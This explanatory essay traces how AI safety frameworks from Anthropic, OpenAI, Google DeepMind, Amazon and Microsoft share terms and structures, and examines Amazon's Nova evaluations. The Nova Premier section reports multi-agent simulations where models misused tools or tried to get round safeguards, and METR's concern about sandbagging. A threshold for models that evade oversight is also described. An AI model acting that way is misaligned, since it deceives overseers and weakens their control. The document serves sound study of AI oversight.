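# Terminology and structure that later AI safety frameworks took from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

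## Safety frameworks and the three companies that wrote the first ones

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" means at or near the most advanced models of the day, and "severe" means disaster on a large scale. The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), the first of these documents, was concerned with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Companies deal with bias, misinformation and other everyday harms under separate policies.

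Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for one. Much of the language in the nine later frameworks also appears in the first three. It is harder to establish whether the later frameworks also contain the same duties, and the answer depends on exactly what the first three companies had promised.

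### Rules for abilities that do not exist yet

In a text for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic asked readers to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of unexpectedly having a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost or supersonic speed. It argued that AI developers are in roughly that position. Anthropic (2026) later described the difficulty this way: risks that are absent when a company writes its policy may then emerge quickly. In September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

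A company in this position could treat a harmless model as if it were dangerous, which is expensive and protects nobody. It could also wait until it has a dangerous model before starting on safeguards, but some of these, such as defences against theft of the model, take a long time to build. The early frameworks instead use a conditional promise, or if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated ability, the company will take a stated action. The company has to take the expensive measures only when tests show that the ability is close.

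A safety framework's commitments have to cover training as well as release. Anthropic distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from possessing one. Even before release, a thief who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

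### The source frameworks in their first versions

Anthropic built its policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a description of dangerous capabilities with containment measures for storing the model and deployment measures for using it. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable for that knowledge to be of practical use. ASL-3 begins where access to a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or where the model shows early signs that it could copy and sustain itself without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 or any higher level, but committed to defining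 ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Strictly speaking, an ASL is the set of safeguards, and "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model that needs the ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), issued as a beta version on 18 December 2023, is organized around four tracked categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI grades a model in each category as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. Only a model graded medium or below with safeguards can be deployed, and only one graded high or below can be developed further. A rise in a single category is enough to trigger the procedure. A Preparedness team runs the tests, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board of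 directors can reverse the decision.

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2024) identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow each one. It called these minimums Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and initially set seven, across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Tests called early warning evaluations are supposed to flag a model before it reaches a CCL. Google DeepMind also defined five security levels and four deployment levels, but had not yet decided which levels each CCL would require. It described the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025.

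The three companies' frameworks had the same purpose but different structures. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* treats Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as the counterpart of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and OpenAI's risk scores, but notes that CCLs and risk scores each follow a single capability, while ASLs are broader. Under Anthropic's scheme, one dangerous capability is enough to move the whole model to a higher ASL, whereas Google DeepMind and OpenAI could respond to a cyber capability with cyber safeguards alone. A later company that wanted to borrow from all three had to choose between these two structures.

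### Uplift, thresholds and the two scores

Uplift is the help that a model gives someone beyond what other available tools and information give. For example, a model that can recite a textbook on pathogens provides no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. If *p*₁ is the chance that a certain kind of person completes a dangerous task with the model, and *p*₀ is the chance with everything except the model, then uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. In 2023, Anthropic sketched an experiment to measure uplift by dividing people about as skilled as real attackers into groups with and without the model and measuring the difference in their success.

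The result therefore depends heavily on what is included in the baseline, *p*₀. Anthropic included search engines and textbooks but deliberately left out other companies' language models. Otherwise, one reckless release by any company would raise the baseline and make every later model look harmless by comparison, which Anthropic called a race to the bottom. It did let the baseline change for other reasons, such as better biological or cyber defences, which could move a model from ASL-3 back down to ASL-2. The second version of OpenAI's framework fixed the baseline for biological and chemical threats at the tools available in 2021.

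A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's, for example, is the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. Companies can't observe directly how near a model is to a threshold, so they infer it from tests, which must give a warning before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for improvements in method). It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. If a model narrowly avoids triggering the warning in one round, its effective compute can therefore increase fourfold before the next round and still leave it below the threshold.

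In practice, it has been hard to judge how far a test result is from a threshold. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

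Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores are a model's risk ratings before and after the company applies safeguards. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on both versions, and to include in the first rating copies that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model that rated high for CBRN without safeguards but medium once the company had taught it to refuse and added filters. OpenAI would still have to harden its security, because a thief could use the model without those safeguards. Anthropic made a similar distinction without using the two terms. A model's ASL depends on what it could do after further training that costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, while red-teaming before release, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, takes place with the protections switched on.

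### Seoul and the frameworks that followed

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary and let companies define thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names three signatories that already had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other thirteen had about nine months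 to publish theirs.

The later frameworks, and the main revisions of the early ones, came in this order:

- 2024: Naver, the South Korean internet company, publishes its AI Safety Framework, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, its AGI Readiness Policy. Anthropic issues version 2.0 of its own policy in October.
- February 2025: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, publish frameworks around the date of the French summit, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, puts out a draft. Google DeepMind (2025) moves to version 2.0 on 4 February. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, soon stands at eleven companies, among them the Canadian developer Cohere.
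- The rest of 2025: Anthropic makes smaller revisions in March and May, and OpenAI replaces its beta with a second version. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appears on 22 September. The chipmaker Nvidia becomes the twelfth company on METR's list.
- 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0 on 24 February and reaches version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows on 17 April. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta and xAI have also brought out fuller frameworks, as have the original three companies, with American and European compliance deadlines approaching.

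According to a later edition of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies that agreed to the commitments still had not published a framework, among them Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### A word, a structure and a commitment

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025. This is a real similarity, but such a count combines things that a company can borrow separately.

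A word is the easiest thing to take from another framework. Amazon uses the term "Critical Capability Thresholds", two words of which are Google DeepMind's, but readers can't learn from the shared words what happens at Amazon when a model crosses one. A structure is an arrangement of parts, such as a series of increasingly strict safeguards or a set of risk categories with a rating in each. Microsoft grades what it calls tracked capabilities from low to critical, much as OpenAI graded its tracked categories. A company can also take a structure and rename it, in which case a search for shared vocabulary will miss it. A commitment is a promise to do, or stop doing, something when a certain thing happens. The overview of xAI's framework refers to thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which leaves the company free to use none of them.

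Anthropic's own policy shows that a framework can keep most of its vocabulary and much of its structure while the promise it makes changes. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a table that matches capability thresholds with safeguards. But the table now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it recommends to the whole industry and cannot commit to alone.

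Outside assessors have criticised the promises in particular. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use at any of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, still wrote of the frameworks' "weak teeth", saying that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

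Four questions help to find out whether a passage contains a commitment and how strong it is.

1. Is the trigger definite? Two informed people with the same test results should be able to agree on whether it has occurred.
2. Is the required response definite? "Appropriate safeguards" could mean almost anything; a named standard of security could not.
3. What stops until the response is ready? It may be training, release, both, or nothing.
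4. Can the company set the rule aside? If it can, it matters who has to agree and whether the public finds out.

The answers will often be mixed. A promise can be strict about what the company must stop doing but leave when to stop almost entirely to the company's judgement.

### The questions put to one sentence of Anthropic's policy

When it introduced the ASL scheme in 2023, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL". Scaling here means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

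Anthropic defined the ASL-3 trigger more precisely for autonomy than for misuse. A model meets the autonomy trigger if it passes at least half of a set of tasks, and it passes a task by succeeding once in ten tries. The five sample tasks include building a simple worm that spreads across badly protected machines and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. Each attempt has a budget of about $1,000, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. An outsider with the logs could check the result, although Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and expected them to change. The misuse trigger is a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophe, with no numerical threshold, and Anthropic was still developing the tests with biosecurity experts.

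The required response is clearer, at least for ASL-3. Before training such a model, Anthropic must have security good enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. Before Anthropic deploys the model, world-class experts must try and fail to get serious help with a catastrophe from it. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. "Unlikely" and "significant" are open to interpretation, but the policy does specify the work required. For ASL-4, it set only a deadline for Anthropic to decide what work to require.

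Anthropic's evaluation protocol mostly prevents the company from choosing whichever delay hurts it less, in training or in release, though the "and/or" earlier in the policy seems to allow that choice. If a model triggers a test before the containment measures are ready, Anthropic pauses training and studies the model. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until those measures are in place, and release waits separately for the deployment measures. If the test proves to have been too cautious, Anthropic may write a new one, update the policy and resume training. Existing customers keep the models they have. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, which suggests that it took the possibility seriously.

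Anthropic could set the rule aside in two ways. The first is a narrow emergency clause. If, for example, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", in consultation with governments and with as much public explanation as possible. The second is ordinary amendment, which the board of directors approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Nobody outside votes on a change, but Anthropic must publish it before acting on it.

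The emergency has not arisen, but Anthropic has amended the policy several times, and in version 3.0 it made its promise to pause conditional. Its stated reason was that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

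## "Critical capability": Google DeepMind's term in Amazon's framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 and organised it by three "Critical Capability Thresholds". Google DeepMind had by then been using the term "Critical Capability Levels" (CCLs) for almost nine months. Both terms refer to capability thresholds, but Amazon set its thresholds at different points, mostly higher than Google DeepMind's, and did not attach a security standard to any of them.

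### How Google DeepMind derives a level

The biosecurity CCLs show how Google DeepMind derives a threshold from a path to harm. In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that many biological threats are out of reach of non-experts, who don't know how much harm biological agents can do or how to acquire and misuse them. A model that supplied this knowledge would remove that obstacle, so Google DeepMind made the ability to supply it a CCL. Experts already have much of this knowledge but might develop a new threat with a model's help, and Google DeepMind wrote a separate CCL for that. For both CCLs, a model's abilities include any that foreseeable further training or added software could bring out.

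Biosecurity therefore had two CCLs in 2024. Cybersecurity also had two, one for automating opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations and one for enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks, for example against national infrastructure. Machine-learning research had a lower CCL for a model that greatly speeds up AI research (the example given was tripling the pace of algorithmic progress) and a higher one for a model that fully automates it at a fraction of the labour cost. The seventh CCL, for autonomy, was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

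Google DeepMind first matched CCLs to security levels in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025, to identify where the strongest protection is needed (Google DeepMind, 2025). It took the levels from a scale for protecting model weights drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation. It recommended level 2 for its CBRN and cyber CCLs, level 3 for accelerating AI research and level 4 for automating it. Google DeepMind reasoned that people with few resources gain the most from help with a CBRN weapon but are unlikely to be able to steal a model from Google, so level 2 is enough. A model that automates AI research could quickly lead anyone with enough computing power to all the other dangerous abilities, so it recommended level 4 even though this could slow innovation.

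This version came out the week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. Amazon therefore had months to study the first version but probably only days for the second. It could have borrowed the idea of graded security from the 2024 text, but it is unlikely to have borrowed the second version's table matching each CCL to a security level.

### The 2026 version and the word "tracked"

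As of July 2026, the newest version on Google DeepMind's list was 3.1, from April. It has five CCLs: one each for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, and two for machine-learning research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the manipulation CCL in September 2025, for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind now recommends a "Security Level 2+" for the three misuse CCLs, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The two research CCLs keep levels 3 and 4.

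These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind allows itself exceptions. It can accept a lower security level if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Outsiders can see which level Google DeepMind thinks appropriate for each CCL, but can't count on the company to meet it.

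The April revision also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" (TCLs), which Flynn and colleagues' updated post describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. A TCL marks a risk of harm that is significant but not severe. So far there are two: one for CBRN, and one for a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out a serious loss of human control. When a model reaches a TCL, Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk. For a CCL, it also makes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

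OpenAI had been using "tracked" since 2023, and Microsoft since early 2025. Google DeepMind lists OpenAI's announcement of its revised framework among the documents that informed version 3.1, along with pages by Anthropic and METR. The leading companies therefore probably borrow from one another as well as supplying terms to later ones. However, Google DeepMind does not credit OpenAI with the word and uses it differently. OpenAI tracks a category, meaning it keeps measuring a whole area of risk, while a TCL is a particular threshold within an area.

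*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but finds the boundary between the two thresholds unclear. For CBRN, they differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google DeepMind does not explain how it would tell the two apart.

### Amazon's thresholds and their nearest counterparts

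Amazon set one threshold in each of three domains. The table lists them beside Google DeepMind's first and current CCLs. Amazon had the most time to study the first ones.

| Domain | Amazon, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Significant help for a non-expert with known biological threats; separately, for an expert with novel ones | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
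| Cyber | Help that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Full automation of opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations; separately, help that enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Taking over entirely from human researchers, from the first research through to deployment, in producing frontier models that pose severe risk | Significant acceleration of AI research; separately, full automation at a fraction of the labour cost | Use that has substantially accelerated AI progress; separately, the ability to automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

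For CBRN weapons, Amazon's framework and the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's both consider people without expertise, but they differ in how much the model has to enable those people to do. Suppose a model raises a non-expert's chance of making and using a weapon from *p*₀ = 1 per cent to *p*₁ = 5 per cent. If *n* people try and each success does harm *h*, the added expected harm is *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*h*, or 0.04*nh*. With enough attempts or a deadly enough weapon, that could reach Google DeepMind's current CCL. The same model would be below Amazon's threshold, which requires a high *p*₁ as well as a large uplift, because someone who fails nineteen times in twenty can't "reliably" produce a weapon.

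Amazon's bar is lower in one respect, because it sets no minimum scale of harm. On a plain reading, a crude chemical weapon would count. Amazon's first domain also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Google DeepMind's 2024 CCLs did not. Google DeepMind widened its biological domain to CBRN only in version 2.0, days before Amazon published, so Amazon can't have taken that scope from the 2024 version. It could have come from OpenAI, which had had a CBRN category since 2023.

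The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Amazon's is "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", and Amazon does not say whether another company's chatbot counts as an existing tool. If it does, Amazon's threshold could allow the race to the bottom that Anthropic wanted to avoid. Google DeepMind is partly exposed to the same problem, because when it judges whether safeguards are good enough, it may take into account that a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected.

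Amazon's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds describe different kinds of danger. To reach Amazon's, a model has to help someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work find previously unknown vulnerabilities. A model that attacked thousands of badly defended hospitals through known weaknesses would have reached one of Google DeepMind's 2024 CCLs without reaching Amazon's threshold. But Amazon does not require an attack on a severe scale. A model that gave moderately skilled people a supply of new, exploitable vulnerabilities would cross its threshold even if no one could show how much damage would follow.

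The two frameworks' thresholds differ most in AI research. Amazon's only threshold corresponds to the higher of Google DeepMind's two CCLs, but it also requires that the model automate deployment and that the systems it produces pose severe risk. Amazon has no counterpart to the lower CCL. If a model tripled the pace of research but still needed some human researchers, Amazon's framework would not require any new safeguards in this domain, while Google DeepMind's would already recommend security level 3.

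Amazon also doesn't tie a named security level to any threshold. It promises safety measures to stop people from eliciting the dangerous capability, and security measures to stop them from stealing the weights or disabling the safeguards. It describes its present security in some detail, including encrypted model data, hardware security tokens for staff and monitoring for insider threats. It calls these practices a baseline for stronger ones it is developing for when models reach the thresholds, but it doesn't say what the stronger ones must achieve or which attackers they must stop. Google DeepMind's recommendations are easy to disregard, but an outsider can at least compare them with what Google does.

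### Testing the model, then the safeguards

Amazon divides its tests into two steps, using terms from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The first, a "maximal capability evaluation", tests the limit of what a model can do. For this, Amazon may use automated benchmarks, red-teaming by experts, and uplift studies. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs the second step, a "safeguards evaluation", to test whether they work. It will not deploy the model until they do.

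The two steps correspond to OpenAI's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores, though Amazon gives no grades. When a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice-president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders approve the safeguards, then review the second set of results before deciding whether to launch.

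The first step is meaningful only if testers draw out the model's full abilities, which is called capability elicitation. A refusal or a blocked answer is evidence about the safeguards, but it shows little about what the model can do. METR lists Amazon among seven companies that address elicitation. However, Amazon does not set a warning point below its thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2024 tests were meant to raise an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of further training, away from a CCL. Amazon tests during training, before deployment and before major updates, but it responds when a result shows that the model has already reached the threshold.

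### Nova Premier

Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable multimodal model in 2025 and could process text, images and video. In July 2025, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues published Amazon's evaluation of it under the framework in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. They found the model safe for public release, but did not specify for any domain what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

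Nova Premier answered 84 per cent of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly in biology and 66 per cent in chemistry, two or three percentage points more than its predecessor, Nova Pro. The gains were larger on practical laboratory work. Nova Premier found the right fix for a faulty procedure 48 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for Nova Pro, and scored 23 per cent on a harder test with open-ended answers, up from Nova Pro's 10 per cent.

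Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked Nova Premier 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts independently scored each answer. The model refused 17 per cent of the questions and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited, exploratory work that the model routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

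That finding is less reassuring than "safe for public release" suggests. The exercise also fell short of Amazon's framework, which defined an uplift study as a controlled comparison between people with and without the model. Here, experts scored the model's answers, and nobody tried to do a task with its help. Nemesys's questions were all about biology, so its conclusion doesn't show how close the model was to the chemical, radiological or nuclear parts of the threshold.

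The cyber tests show more clearly what happens when a company combines the two steps. Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on questions about security, but no better on forty capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode data to find a hidden string. Krishna and colleagues describe one challenge in which the model planned an attack correctly before content filters stopped it from producing working code. They attribute several other failures to the model's safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the unchanged score partly reflects that training, and Nova Premier may be more capable than the score suggests. Amazon's security teams also asked the model to write malware that evades detection and to look for flaws in old versions of open-source software. Their favourable conclusion rested on the model's refusals and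 filters, which the second step is supposed to test.

In AI research the conclusion is safer, largely because the threshold is so high. Nova Premier is far from being able to replace a research department. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, it could plan and debug but often did not finish the tasks. In one, it worked out the structure of a damaged language model and rebuilt part of it, then submitted a version that crashed. METR reviewed the records of six tasks and found every solution either non-functional or clearly worse than the reference solutions.

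Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on research problems. AI judges flagged unsafe behaviour, such as misuse of tools or attempts to get round safeguards, in 56 per cent of the scenarios with Nova Premier and 33 per cent with Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and decided that none crossed a threshold. METR found no sign of sabotage or strategic deception in the records it saw, but noted that filters had been active during these trials. It recommended repeating some trials with the safeguards off to rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. METR still judged that Nova Premier had not crossed the AI research threshold.

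### Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon used the same three thresholds for its next evaluation, published in January as *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). In its technical report on the Nova 2 family, Amazon puts Nova 2.0 Lite, despite its name, ahead of Nova Premier in solving problems with several steps and in working as an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by itself.

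The two models scored similarly on the biology and chemistry tests. Amazon added the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in difficult virology procedures. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent and Nova Premier 30 per cent, while expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent. These scores are relevant to the phrase "expert-level" in Amazon's threshold, although answering test questions is not the same as teaching someone to build a weapon. Krishna and colleagues do not discuss how the scores relate to that phrase.

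Nemesys ran a much bigger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but gave a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. Krishna and colleagues don't report the size of the effect, so readers can't tell how close it came to the "material uplift" in the threshold. Their conclusion that the model does not enable material uplift for weaponisation depends on a difference between "meaningful" and "material" that they never explain.

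Amazon acted sensibly here, but its framework didn't require it to do anything, because the framework had only one threshold in the domain and the radiological finding fell between harmless and critical. Google DeepMind began to cover that gap three months later with its CBRN TCL. A similar rule would have required Amazon to assess the finding and respond to it.

The cyber tests were also more demanding than before. Testers connected Nova 2.0 Lite to Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic corporate networks. They let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They found only marginal gains, in cloud security, and placed the model below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues describe that threshold inconsistently. At one point they say it means enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, although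 the framework refers to a moderately skilled actor. A model has to do much more for a beginner than for someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of the subject.

METR again judged that the model did not cross the AI research threshold. It relied mainly on RE-Bench records and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied, and on information that helped it rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities. Amazon also gave METR information that let it put an upper limit on the delay between internal use of the model and public release. The framework requires no separate approval for that period. Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, but the METR statement they reproduce concerns only the AI research threshold.

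Amazon plans to publish reports on other models in the family as they become generally available. According to *Nova (Amazon)* on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Nova 2 Pro was still in preview in mid-2026, with early access for some customers. Its testing could therefore remain unpublished while those customers were already using it.

The framework appears to have changed less than the tests. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year, but its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (November 2025) and the Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation both still refer to the February 2025 text.

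### What "critical" means at each company

Google DeepMind originally applied "critical" to every threshold in its framework. Both CCLs for AI research are critical, and they differ in the recommended security. The word has had a narrower meaning since April 2026, because the framework now also has thresholds for significant harm that are "tracked" rather than critical.

Amazon's framework has no level below critical. Amazon therefore publishes the same verdict for a harmless model as for one that, like Nova Premier in biology, already has some of the abilities needed to cross the critical threshold.

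OpenAI and Microsoft use "critical" for the top grade of a scale, so a model graded only "high" can still be dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 rules barred further development of a model that was still critical with safeguards in place, whereas Amazon can deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold once its safeguards pass their tests.

The model that raises a non-expert's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent could therefore be "critical" under Google DeepMind's framework, below "critical" under Amazon's, and perhaps "high" under OpenAI's or Microsoft's. If all four companies announced that their newest models were not critical, Google DeepMind's announcement would rule out the widest range of dangerous capabilities.

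## Tracked categories and risk levels: OpenAI's scheme in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's framework shares a grading system with OpenAI's. It has a list of tracked risks, four grades from low to critical, separate scores before and after safeguards, and a rule that only models graded low or medium can be released to users. Some of its thresholds also follow OpenAI's wording. But Microsoft attached fewer consequences to the critical grade than OpenAI did, and it still uses parts of the system that OpenAI dropped two months after Microsoft's framework came out.

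### OpenAI's scheme in December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four tracked categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy). OpenAI chose them as "tripwires", the smallest set of dangers that would have to emerge before any catastrophe the company could reasonably imagine. Persuasion includes deception, and model autonomy includes self-replication and AI research. OpenAI thought the list was almost certainly incomplete and gave its Preparedness team the ongoing job of looking for new categories.

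Tracking a category meant testing for it repeatedly and updating its grade on a scorecard. OpenAI planned to run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It described the four grades separately for each category and gave a reason for each grade. In persuasion, for example, the writing of a model graded low is about as persuasive as a poor article, and that of a model graded medium is about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A model graded high matches a "country-wide change agent", which could change the result of an election. A model graded critical can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI called the levels above low speculative and expected to refine them.

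OpenAI had to harden its security by the time a model's pre-mitigation score reached high in any category, so a forecast of a high score was enough to start the work. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

OpenAI also required dependable evidence that a model with a critical pre-mitigation score would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Work that made the model safer could continue in any case.

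The post-mitigation score depends partly on who can use the model. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted users could be an effective safeguard, so the same model might score high if released publicly and medium if released only to a few vetted laboratories.

These rules were still current when Microsoft was finishing its framework. In a 7 February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) restated the limit on further development.

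### Microsoft's two rounds of tests

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) grew out of the Seoul commitments. It tracks three capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, help with offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. It does not track persuasion.

Microsoft added a screening step to OpenAI's procedure. Before testing a model for any tracked capability, it checks "leading indicators", which are the model's scores on benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. Microsoft screens every model it expects to be at the frontier, and every model whose initial training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, because easier ones leave little room to show further improvement. It repeats the screening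 at several stages before release and at least every six months.

The first round is meant to save effort, since Microsoft builds many models for speed or low cost, and few of them need expensive tests by weapons experts. A model goes on to the second round only if it shows "frontier capabilities", which Microsoft defined as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. A Microsoft model that only equalled a dangerous model already released by a rival would not meet this definition. OpenAI tested for the dangers themselves, so a model's rank against its competitors didn't matter. Microsoft intends to screen more directly for tracked capabilities as the tests improve. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* drops the definition but still makes the second round depend on "frontier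 capabilities".

The second round, a "deeper capability assessment", leads to the pre-mitigation score. Testers fine-tune the model, connect it to tools and refine their prompts, putting in about as much effort as real attackers could. Microsoft then adds a "holistic risk assessment" of conditions outside the model, which differs from OpenAI's method in two ways.

Microsoft measures uplift against currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a non-expert has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon with textbooks and a search engine, 4 per cent with a freely available model, and 5 per cent with Microsoft's new model. The uplift is four percentage points against the textbooks and search engines that OpenAI named in 2023, but only one point against Microsoft's baseline. One argument for Microsoft's approach is that withholding a model that adds one point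 would prevent little harm. But the approach allows the race to the bottom that Anthropic tried to rule out.

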